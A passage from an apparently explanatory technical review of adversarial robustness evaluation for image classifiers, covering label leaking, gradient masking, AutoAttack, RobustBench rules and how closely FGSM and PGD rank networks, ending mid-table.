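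Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a perturbation so simple and predictable that a network trained on perturbed images can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

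The effect vanished with attacks that don't need the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. An MNIST network from the original FGSM work also leaked, but only 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused far more errors than the leaks corrected, which is why nobody had noticed them.

They advise against testing robustness with FGSM in its usual form and suggest replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, the two labels are the same and so are the perturbations, so the replacement only affects images that the network gets wrong when clean. The accuracy above 76.6% must come from those images, so the replacement can remove the impossible figures. It doesn't make FGSM any better at making the network misclassify the other images.

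*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy even when the attack had no access to the true labels, and offers a different explanation. After one-step training, the gradients before and after the perturbation were slightly negatively correlated at some budgets, so a step along the gradient could lower the loss. This is the same overshoot as on the curve 3d − 4d². Both mechanisms may contribute to the rise, but changing the label prevents only the leak.

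### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients don't lead attacks to them. It is easier to miss than label leaking because it can occur without producing an impossible number.

Kurakin and colleagues trained another ImageNet network on one-step perturbations towards the least-likely class, which don't use the true label. At 8/255, the network scored 74.5% against the same one-step attack, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. Its accuracy against many small steps towards the least-likely class was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network, so the one-step test had missed nearly all of the adversarial examples.

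*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains how this can happen. Training on one-step examples rewards a low loss on those examples, and a network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, or it can change its loss surface so that a single step no longer finds a damaging perturbation. The paper examined the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and found strong evidence for the second:

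- The one-step and multi-step perturbations had less in common. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on an undefended network and 0.02 on this one.
- The gradient hadn't become small. Its average size was 0.17, against 0.10 on the undefended network, but the loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient was a poor guide to the rest of the box.
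- At a budget of 16/256, one-step perturbations computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors. Perturbations computed on an undefended network of a different design caused 36.3% when the researchers simply copied them over.

The last result is especially telling, because an attacker without the weights did more damage than one who had them.

Training can produce gradient masking by accident, but a defence can also have it built in. Athalye and colleagues call the built-in kind obfuscated gradients and distinguish three forms, each with its own remedy:

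| Form | Cause | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step that has no useful derivative, or numerical instability | Keep the step when computing the output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop run on each input | Rewrite the problem in variables whose gradients stay usable |

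"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and PGD training was one of the two that showed no sign of doing so. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially.

### Warning signs

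Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

| Result | Why it shouldn't happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | An iterative attack can search more of the same box |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows |
| Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |
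| A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate | The larger box contains the smaller one |
| With no effective limit on the perturbation, some images still survive | The attacker could replace the image altogether |

As an example of the last check, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10% on CIFAR-10. If accuracy under PGD is 30% at that ε, PGD is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

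These signs show that an attack is failing but don't identify the cause. In the computer-security study, PGD was weaker than FGSM because its step size was too small, and the models' gradients may have been fine. An evaluator should therefore rule out bad settings before attributing the failure to the defence.

The absence of all five signs is weak evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. The list doesn't cover every case of obfuscation, as Athalye and colleagues had said themselves. Several checks compare one attack with another, so they can't expose a weakness that every attack in the comparison misses.

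### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has no settings to choose and a failure of one attack needn't spoil the result. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps to maximise cross-entropy.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
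3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores. It has 5,000 queries per image and needs no gradient, so masked gradients can't mislead it directly.

An image that survives all four has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class.

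The second attack deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computed gradient can round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it is. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another. In its untargeted form it is

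DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 3, the loss is −2/7, or about −0.29. With scores of 10,000, 8,000 and 3,000 it is exactly the same. The loss becomes positive only when the label is wrong.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. The selection below includes two networks by Mądry and colleagues and defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). Figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the accuracy the original paper reported.

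| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
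| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

All of the four attacks except Square Attack nearly agree on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. On each of the other networks, at least one attack is far off, and which one varies. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the Xiao network, where random search works best. APGD-CE barely lowers the accuracy of the Atzmon network, whose gradients are almost all zero. Dividing that network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD's result much more accurate.

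AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. For the one exception, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. PGD could therefore match AutoAttack, but only with far more computation. AutoAttack was also a single fixed procedure, which made it hard to run badly.

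AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on the Xiao network with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The overestimate is usually much smaller. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 attacks against ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of the models and 0.99 points lower on the tenth. A pair of attacks from the same paper also lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, in about a quarter of the time.

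A different objection is that AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistic because even simple detectors catch almost all of them. That matters for anyone who can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, but it doesn't affect the bound on A, which depends only on whether an error exists somewhere in the box.

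### How far PGD still is from AutoAttack

The gap between the two tests remains wide for some models. Pan and Yao compared 21 training methods on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and these four show how much the gap varies. LIET and SSAT are single-step methods.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | PGD-50 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.74% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 |
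| PGD training with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.28% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 56.12% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.70% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |

For SSAT, going from 20 PGD steps to 50 lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points, but AutoAttack then lowered it by another 13 points. A levelling-off shows that more steps of the same attack won't help much, but not how far accuracy would fall with a different loss or target class.

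Subtracting a standard correction from PGD results wouldn't work either, because the gap varies by method. It is between 4.4 and 6.4 points for 17 of the 21 methods, but smaller for both versions of PGD training and more than twice as large for SSAT and one other method. Strong models also have gaps. On the ten leading models that Xie and colleagues tested, PGD with 100 steps gave accuracies 2.2 to 6.9 points above AutoAttack's.

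Pan's November 2026 results look more favourable to PGD. Pan used Kendall's coefficient to compare which of 500 validation images survive each attack. The coefficient is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. PGD-20 with five restarts ordered the images almost exactly as AutoAttack did, with a coefficient of 0.984 per model.

Two attacks can agree on which images are easier to break even when one breaks more of them, so this agreement is compatible with the gaps in accuracy. PGD with restarts is therefore a reasonable tool for studying which images are vulnerable, even where it overstates how many can resist attack. However, the evidence comes from only a small set of images and one family of experiments.

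The agreement also may not hold on models with masked gradients. Two of Pan's training runs ended in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness during single-step training. The resulting networks had clean accuracies above 92% and about 25% accuracy under PGD-50, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. In a related run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% just as ten-step PGD began to break the network. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so together they couldn't move a value from the clean image to the edge of an 8/255 box.

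### What RobustBench requires, and where FGSM and PGD remain useful

RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Croce and colleagues run it themselves on each submitted model. To keep the results meaningful, they accept only classifiers that

- generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input,
- give the same output every time for the same input, and
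- don't run an optimisation loop when classifying.

A submission also needs a public paper and the trained weights, though the leaderboard can temporarily list a model without weights as unverified. AutoAttack checks for the black-box warning sign automatically and prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

A June 2026 copy of RobustBench's documentation, held by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, contains the same three restrictions. In it, RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for one particular defence, as a complement to AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy, so a successful adaptive attack can lower a model's figure after publication.

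FGSM remains useful for quickly refuting a robustness claim. If it reduces a model's accuracy to 10%, the true robust accuracy is at most 10%, whatever other attacks find. Testers also need an FGSM result to check for the first warning sign, which is that PGD lowers accuracy less than FGSM does.

PGD takes little enough compute to run throughout training. Pan and Yao run PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to decide which version of a network to keep, and use AutoAttack only on the final choice. The final test is necessary because PGD-10 can overstate robustness. In one of Pan's runs, the selected network had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack.

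PGD is also a good starting point for an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues used it against defences with an ℓ∞ limit, after repairing the gradients that those defences had obscured. For example, RobustBench's rules exclude defences that randomise their inputs, but a tester can still attack such a defence with PGD by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step.

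## How closely FGSM and PGD agree

FGSM needs a twentieth of the computation of PGD-20, so a tester with thousands of models to compare would gladly use FGSM alone if it gave the same verdict. The two attacks can agree in three different ways:

- **Equal levels.** Both attacks leave a model with about the same accuracy.
- **Similar perturbations.** Both attacks change an image in about the same way.
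- **Same ordering.** Both attacks rank a set of models in about the same order, from most to least robust.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose three models keep 60%, 55% and 50% of their accuracy under FGSM, and 50%, 45% and 40% under PGD. Each model's figure is ten points lower under PGD, but the order is the same. If three other models score 51%, 50% and 49% under FGSM and 49%, 50% and 51% under PGD, each figure changes by at most two points, but the order is reversed.

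On a linear model with two classes, FGSM and PGD produce exactly the same perturbations and robust accuracy. This match is not guaranteed for deep networks, so a tester has to measure each kind of agreement.

### Levels and perturbations

The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD widens as the perturbation budget grows. In Wu and colleagues' collection of adversarially trained networks, the most robust design has 69.8% accuracy under FGSM and 69.2% under PGD-20 at a budget of 3/255, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. At 8/255, the accuracies are 53.7% and 48.2%, a gap of 5.5 points.

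*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) gives the usual explanation for a widening gap between the success rates of single-step and multi-step attacks, which is that the loss is curving inside the box. If the loss were close enough to linear, one step would find nearly the same maximum as many steps, and the two kinds of attack would succeed about equally often.

Cosine similarity compares the perturbations themselves. For two perturbations δ and δ′ it is

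cos(δ, δ′) = (δ₁δ′₁ + … + δₙδ′ₙ) / (‖δ‖ · ‖δ′‖)

where ‖δ‖ is the straight-line length of δ. The result runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. It has a simple meaning when both perturbations sit at corners of the box, as FGSM's do apart from clipping and zero gradients. Every entry is then +ε or −ε, and the formula reduces to 1 − 2q, where q is the share of input values that the two attacks move in opposite directions. If they disagree on 307 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, or about 10%, the similarity is 0.8.

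By this conversion, the average similarity of 0.13 that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* measured on an undefended ImageNet network would mean that one-step and multi-step attacks moved about 43% of the values in opposite directions. (PGD perturbations don't always end at a corner, so this is only a rough translation.)

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured how similar FGSM and PGD perturbations are on networks that start out robust. They took a Swin transformer, an attention-based image network, that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. In this experiment they fine-tuned (continued training) only its final layer, using FGSM examples made from the object photographs of Caltech256, with budgets up to 32/255. On the test images they compared the FGSM perturbation to one from PGD-7 with step size ε/4.

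As ε grew, the average cosine similarity fell and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD, both in the loss it reached and in the errors it caused. Zhao and Bagchi describe the similarity as still high at 4/255 and 8/255, the usual budgets. The result fits the geometry, because the gradient has more room to change sign in a larger box and only PGD can adjust to the change. However, Zhao and Bagchi used a different fine-tuned model at each budget, so differences between the models may explain part of the fall.

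FGSM and PGD can perturb an image in dissimilar ways and still both make the model misclassify it, because an image can have many adversarial examples. The cosine similarity between the perturbations helps to explain why accuracies differ under the two attacks, but a tester choosing between models needs to compare the models' rankings under each attack directly.

### Measuring whether two orderings match

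Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, starts by replacing each accuracy with a rank. Let dᵢ be the difference between model i's rank under FGSM and its rank under PGD. If no models are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n · (n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient, written τ, looks at every pair of models and checks whether both attacks favour the same one:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

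Five models show how the two work:

| Model | Rank under FGSM | Rank under PGD | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Of the ten pairs, only C–D and C–E are in opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both attacks put in the same order, here 80%.

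*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which ranks attacks instead of models, explains how to interpret Spearman's coefficient. A highly positive value means the order has hardly changed, a value near zero means it has changed substantially, and a negative value means it has tended to reverse.

Both coefficients ignore the size of the differences between models, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers either coefficient by the same amount whether they are 0.01 or ten points apart. Each coefficient also describes a particular set of models, and adding or removing a few can change it a great deal.

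### 6,466 adversarially trained designs

The highest agreement comes from NAS-RobBench-201, a dataset that Wu and colleagues built for neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the design of a network. Each design repeats a small cell with six connections. Each connection has five options, including a 3 × 3 convolution and no operation, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

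Wu and colleagues trained all 6,466 with PGD-7 at 8/255 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They did this three times on each of three image sets, which took about 107,000 hours of GPU time. They then tested every network with FGSM and PGD-20. For comparison, they took the accuracies that Jung and colleagues had published for the same designs after ordinary training. These are the Spearman coefficients on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

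| Accuracies compared | Adversarially trained | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.998 | 0.487 |
| Clean and FGSM | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Clean and PGD | 0.985 | 0.322 |

With 6,466 models, a Spearman coefficient of 0.998 still allows a model's rank under FGSM to differ considerably from its rank under PGD. The root-mean-square difference in rank, calculated from Spearman's formula, is about 118 places. It is about 1,890 places for the undefended networks and would be 2,640 for two unrelated orderings. FGSM can therefore separate good adversarially trained designs from bad ones, but it may not identify the best ten.

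A stronger objection is that clean accuracy predicts the PGD ordering with a coefficient of 0.985 and requires no attack. The collection includes many weak designs that do badly on every test, which makes any two measures of quality look closely related. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and robust orderings match well among the lower-ranked designs but differ more among the better ones.

However, FGSM and PGD accuracy still agree after allowing for what each shares with clean accuracy. Their partial correlation, which estimates this remaining agreement, is about 0.93 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.47 for the undefended ones, calculated from the table.

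Wu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attack matters in practice. They ran three search algorithms, each of which could look up the accuracy of 150 designs, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows the selected designs' PGD accuracy at 8/255. The best available design reached 48.2%.

| Accuracy that guided the search | Local search | Regularised evolution | Random search |
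|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.1% |

FGSM and PGD gave the same result to one decimal place with all three algorithms. Clean accuracy did nearly as well, so this is an easy test for the attacks. The result depended more on the algorithm than on which accuracy was used.

The orderings seem to agree even better at smaller budgets. Wu and colleagues correlated FGSM and PGD accuracy with accuracy on 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise. At 3/255, the FGSM and PGD correlations matched to three decimal places for 14 of the 15 kinds. At 8/255, they differed by no more than 0.004.

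Testing with FGSM instead of PGD-20 saves very little computation in a study like this one. Adversarially training a single CIFAR-10 network took about 50 × 50,000 × 8 = 20 million gradient computations, counting seven for the attack and one for the weight update. Testing the network with PGD-20 takes another 200,000, or 1% of that. FGSM saves much only when the networks are already trained and testing accounts for most of the computation.

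### Why the undefended designs disagree

The coefficient may be 0.487 because PGD leaves too little accuracy to rank, because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the rest of the box, or because the two attacks had incompatible settings.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that the results of Jung and colleagues are uninformative under strong attacks. At 8/255, PGD reduces the accuracy of these networks to near zero. Chance then has more influence on the order of the networks, which can lower a rank correlation even though the closeness of the accuracies doesn't lower it directly. For example, a network with 0.5% accuracy gets 50 of 10,000 test images right and one with 0.6% gets 60, a difference that sampling alone could easily produce.

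The order can also reverse for a systematic reason, since a weak network may be harder to reduce to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues report figures for adversarially trained networks at very large budgets, which show this happening. One network in the table has operations on all six connections, and the other has only two left:

| PGD budget | All six connections | Two connections |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.46% | 53.20% |
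| 8/255 | 48.26% | 31.91% |
| 16/255 | 17.74% | 13.93% |
| 32/255 | 0.83% | 1.93% |
| 64/255 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The better network has higher accuracy until the attack reduces both networks' accuracy almost to zero, when the weaker one overtakes it. An undefended network's accuracy probably falls that low at a much smaller perturbation budget. The extreme case is the classifier that answers "frog" for every image, which would rank near the top when most accuracies are close to zero because its own stays at 10%.

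Correlations with the adversarially trained versions of the same designs also suggest that undefended PGD figures carry little information. A design's PGD accuracy after adversarial training has a correlation of 0.937 with its undefended FGSM accuracy, but only 0.382 with its undefended PGD accuracy. Jung and colleagues found that FGSM orderings correlated positively between image sets, while orderings from the multi-step attacks had correlations close to zero or negative.

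Near-zero accuracy can't fully explain the disagreement, because the attacks already disagree at 1/255, where accuracy is much higher. Jung and colleagues ran local search on their undefended CIFAR-10 networks, guided either by clean accuracy or by FGSM accuracy at 1/255. They then tested the selected designs with several attacks at the same budget. APGD-CE is the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack also uses.

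| Attack at 1/255 | Search guided by clean accuracy | Search guided by FGSM | Best in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.95% | 69.10% | 69.24% |
| PGD | 41.17% | 48.27% | 58.85% |
| APGD-CE | 18.74% | 23.18% | 54.02% |

Searching for designs by FGSM accuracy captured 97% of the possible improvement under FGSM, about 40% under PGD and about 13% under APGD-CE. FGSM accuracy is therefore a useful guide here, but it doesn't capture most of what distinguishes the designs that withstand stronger attacks.

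FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. Jung and colleagues measured how strongly each network's output scores respond to tiny input changes and compared this with the robustness rankings. The measure tracked the FGSM rankings well. It tracked the multi-step rankings at small perturbation budgets but not at larger ones, and the match was worst for APGD-CE. This is expected if FGSM results mostly reflect the gradient near the image, while PGD results reflect the network's behavior further away.

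This differs from gradient masking. PGD causes many errors in these undefended networks by following their gradients and recomputing them at each step. With masking, the perturbations themselves are weak. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, one-step perturbations computed on networks trained with such perturbations were less effective even when applied to undefended networks.

Wu and colleagues checked their adversarially trained collection for gradient masking by testing the most robust design at each of five sparsity levels. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did on all five, and reduced it to zero when the perturbation budget was large enough. The one warning sign was on the sparsest design, where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 44.27% at 3/255, while PGD lowered it only to 45.28%. Five designs out of 6,466 are a small sample, but PGD training does little to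 encourage gradient masking.

Jung and colleagues target the least-likely class in their PGD formula but not in their FGSM attack, so the attacks they compare differ in target as well as in number of steps.

This mismatch probably isn't the main cause. APGD-CE has no target class and adjusts its step sizes automatically, yet FGSM accuracy predicted APGD-CE accuracy even less well than it predicted PGD accuracy. The best explanation is that FGSM and multi-step attacks measure different things on undefended networks, and that at 8/255 the remaining PGD accuracies are also too small to rank reliably.

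### Ten undefended networks, and a correlation that changes sign

A much smaller collection shows the disagreement in full. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared network designs that people had made by hand with designs that search algorithms had found. All of the networks had ordinary training only. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole box. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with the ranks in brackets:

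| Network | Type | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | Searched | 96.94 | 66.08 (1) | 11.10 (6) |
| PC-DARTS | Searched | 97.05 | 60.55 (2) | 9.84 (7) |
| P-DARTS | Searched | 97.12 | 58.67 (3) | 9.31 (8) |
| DARTS | Searched | 97.03 | 58.53 (4) | 7.09 (9) |
| DenseNet-169 | Hand-designed | 94.74 | 53.53 (5) | 26.21 (1) |
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 93.48 | 52.43 (6) | 24.27 (2) |
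| VGG-16 | Hand-designed | 94.07 | 52.42 (7) | 20.03 (5) |
| ProxylessNAS | Searched | 97.92 | 51.73 (8) | 3.22 (10) |
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 94.76 | 50.94 (9) | 24.06 (3) |
| ResNet-50 | Hand-designed | 94.38 | 50.05 (10) | 23.45 (4) |

Under FGSM, networks found by architecture search average 59.1% accuracy and hand-designed ones 51.9%. Under PGD, the averages are 8.1% and 23.6%. A researcher who ran only one of these attacks would conclude that architecture search makes networks more robust if it was FGSM, and less robust if it was PGD.

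Devaguptapu and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but their table is enough to calculate them. The squared rank differences add up to 212, so

ρ = 1 − 6 · 212 / (10 · 99) ≈ −0.28

Among the five searched networks, however, FGSM and PGD rank the networks in the same order (ρ = 1.0). Among the five hand-designed ones, ρ = 0.7, and the ranks follow the same pattern as models A to E above, with VGG-16 as model C.

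Two positive correlations can combine into a negative one because pooling the networks adds a new kind of comparison, between a searched network and a hand-designed one. Counting pairs shows the effect:

| Pairs | Number | Same order under both attacks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both searched | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Both hand-designed | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| One of each | 25 | 3 | −0.76 |
| All | 45 | 21 | −0.07 |

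The attacks agree on 18 of the 20 pairs within a type but on only 3 of the 25 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs outnumber the others, so they cancel out the agreement within each type. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In the dataset of Wu and colleagues, pooling has the opposite effect because mixing very weak and very strong designs pushes the coefficient towards 1.

The value of −0.28 shouldn't be taken too literally, since two unrelated orderings of ten networks would often produce a coefficient at least this far from zero. The split between hand-designed and searched networks is much clearer, with every hand-designed network beating every searched one under PGD.

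The same calculation gives very different results for the other image sets in the paper:

| Image set | Networks | Spearman's ρ, FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | −0.67 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.85 |
| Flowers-102 | 9 | 0.80 |

On ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, the searched and hand-designed networks overlap under both attacks, so pairs with one network of each type do little to lower the agreement between FGSM and PGD. On CIFAR-100 the two types separate, as they do on CIFAR-10, but here the agreement is also poor within the searched networks (ρ = −0.2), because NSGA-Net comes first of the four under FGSM and last under PGD.

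Adding a random starting point to FGSM doesn't make it agree with PGD. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this variant and PGD is about −0.05, and ProxylessNAS ranks first under the variant but last under PGD. By contrast, a self-adjusting PGD attack with ten restarts ranks all ten networks in the same order as plain PGD.

Even so, the PGD order may not reflect true robustness. The hand-designed networks keep 20% to 26% of their accuracy under this ten-step attack, but the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested kept only 3.5% under PGD-20, and AutoAttack has reduced another such network to 0%. If all ten networks have a true robust accuracy close to zero, the PGD order reflects only how hard each one is for PGD to break, and there is no real order of robustness for FGSM to match.

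### The same designs after adversarial training

Feng and colleagues tested four of these ten designs after PGD training. Comparing the two papers shows how much the training changes, although the settings weren't identical. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255:

| Design | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, PGD-10 | PGD-trained, FGSM | PGD-trained, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.43% | 24.27% | 54.64% | 45.86% |
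| DenseNet-121 | 50.94% | 24.06% | 58.46% | 50.49% |
| DARTS | 58.53% | 7.09% | 58.74% | 50.45% |
| P-DARTS | 58.67% | 9.31% | 59.12% | 51.32% |

Spearman's coefficient between the FGSM and PGD rankings of the four designs is −0.6 without adversarial training and 0.8 with it. With adversarial training, the rankings differ only in the order of DenseNet-121 and DARTS, whose PGD accuracies are 0.04 points, or four test images, apart.

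PGD training raised DARTS's accuracy under PGD from about 7% to 50% but hardly changed its accuracy under FGSM, so an evaluation using only FGSM would barely distinguish the defended version from the undefended one. The undefended NSGA-Net, with 66.08% under FGSM, would also rank above all nine PGD-trained networks that have FGSM results in the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Feng and colleagues, where the best of the nine reaches 60.20%.

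Across those nine PGD-trained networks, which include both searched and hand-designed ones, the correlation between FGSM and PGD-20 is 0.93. The nine rank in the same order under PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Mixing searched and hand-designed networks is therefore much less of a problem when all of them are PGD-trained.

The agreement can still fail for an individual network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Feng and colleagues compared their own PGD-trained design with two others:

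| Network | FGSM | PGD-20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.08% | 13.94% | 2.14 |
| P-DARTS | 24.36% | 22.74% | 1.62 |
| Design found by Feng and colleagues | 32.81% | 15.72% | 17.09 |

Their design beats P-DARTS by more than eight points under FGSM but loses by seven under PGD. Its accuracy is 17 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, while the other networks have gaps of about two points. Testing with FGSM alone would not have revealed this gap, which is a good reason to test the network with AutoAttack.

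### When FGSM can stand in for PGD

FGSM can replace PGD outright on a linear model with two classes. It is also a reasonable substitute for a first ranking of deep networks when:

- all of them have had the same multi-step adversarial training,
- the budget is no larger than the one used in training, and
- the differences that matter are large compared with the usual disagreement between the attacks.

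A tester could use FGSM to discard the clearly weaker networks and run PGD or AutoAttack on the rest. Because a network's rank typically shifts by 118 places, a shortlist of several hundred of the 6,466 designs would be much safer than one of ten.

FGSM is a poor substitute for PGD when ranking undefended networks at 8/255 or comparing networks with different kinds of training. It is especially risky for networks trained on one-step examples, because its agreement with PGD can collapse partway through training. It also can't replace PGD for measuring robust accuracy, since even PGD-trained networks are typically several points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD at 8/255.

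*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides each model's FGSM and PGD accuracy by its clean accuracy and takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. Averaging doesn't resolve a difference in accuracy under the two attacks. Counting only the images the model classifies correctly under both attacks would give a tighter bound on its true robust accuracy.

A tester who is unsure whether FGSM is enough can run both attacks on a sample of the models and calculate the rank correlation. The sample should include every type of design and training in the full set. It also helps to calculate the coefficient within each group as well as for the whole sample, and to plot FGSM accuracy against PGD accuracy. In a plot of the ten undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the searched and hand-designed ones would form two separate clusters, which the single coefficient of −0.28 does not show.

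## Training on FGSM or PGD examples

FGSM training and PGD training differ only in the attack that generates the training examples. FGSM training takes about a quarter to a third as long as PGD training, but in its plain form it often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD within a fraction of an epoch while its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

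### One training step

A training step processes a batch of images together, often 128 of them. With FGSM, the step has four stages:

1. Run the network forward on the clean images and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation as far as the input, and move every input value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Run the network forward on the perturbed images.
4. Run backpropagation again to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.

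For each batch, FGSM training uses one forward and one backward pass to perturb the images, then another of each to update the weights. PGD training with seven attack steps computes the gradient and perturbs the images seven times, each time starting from the latest perturbed images, and then updates the weights once.

| Training | Gradient computations for the attack | For the weight update | Total |
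|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
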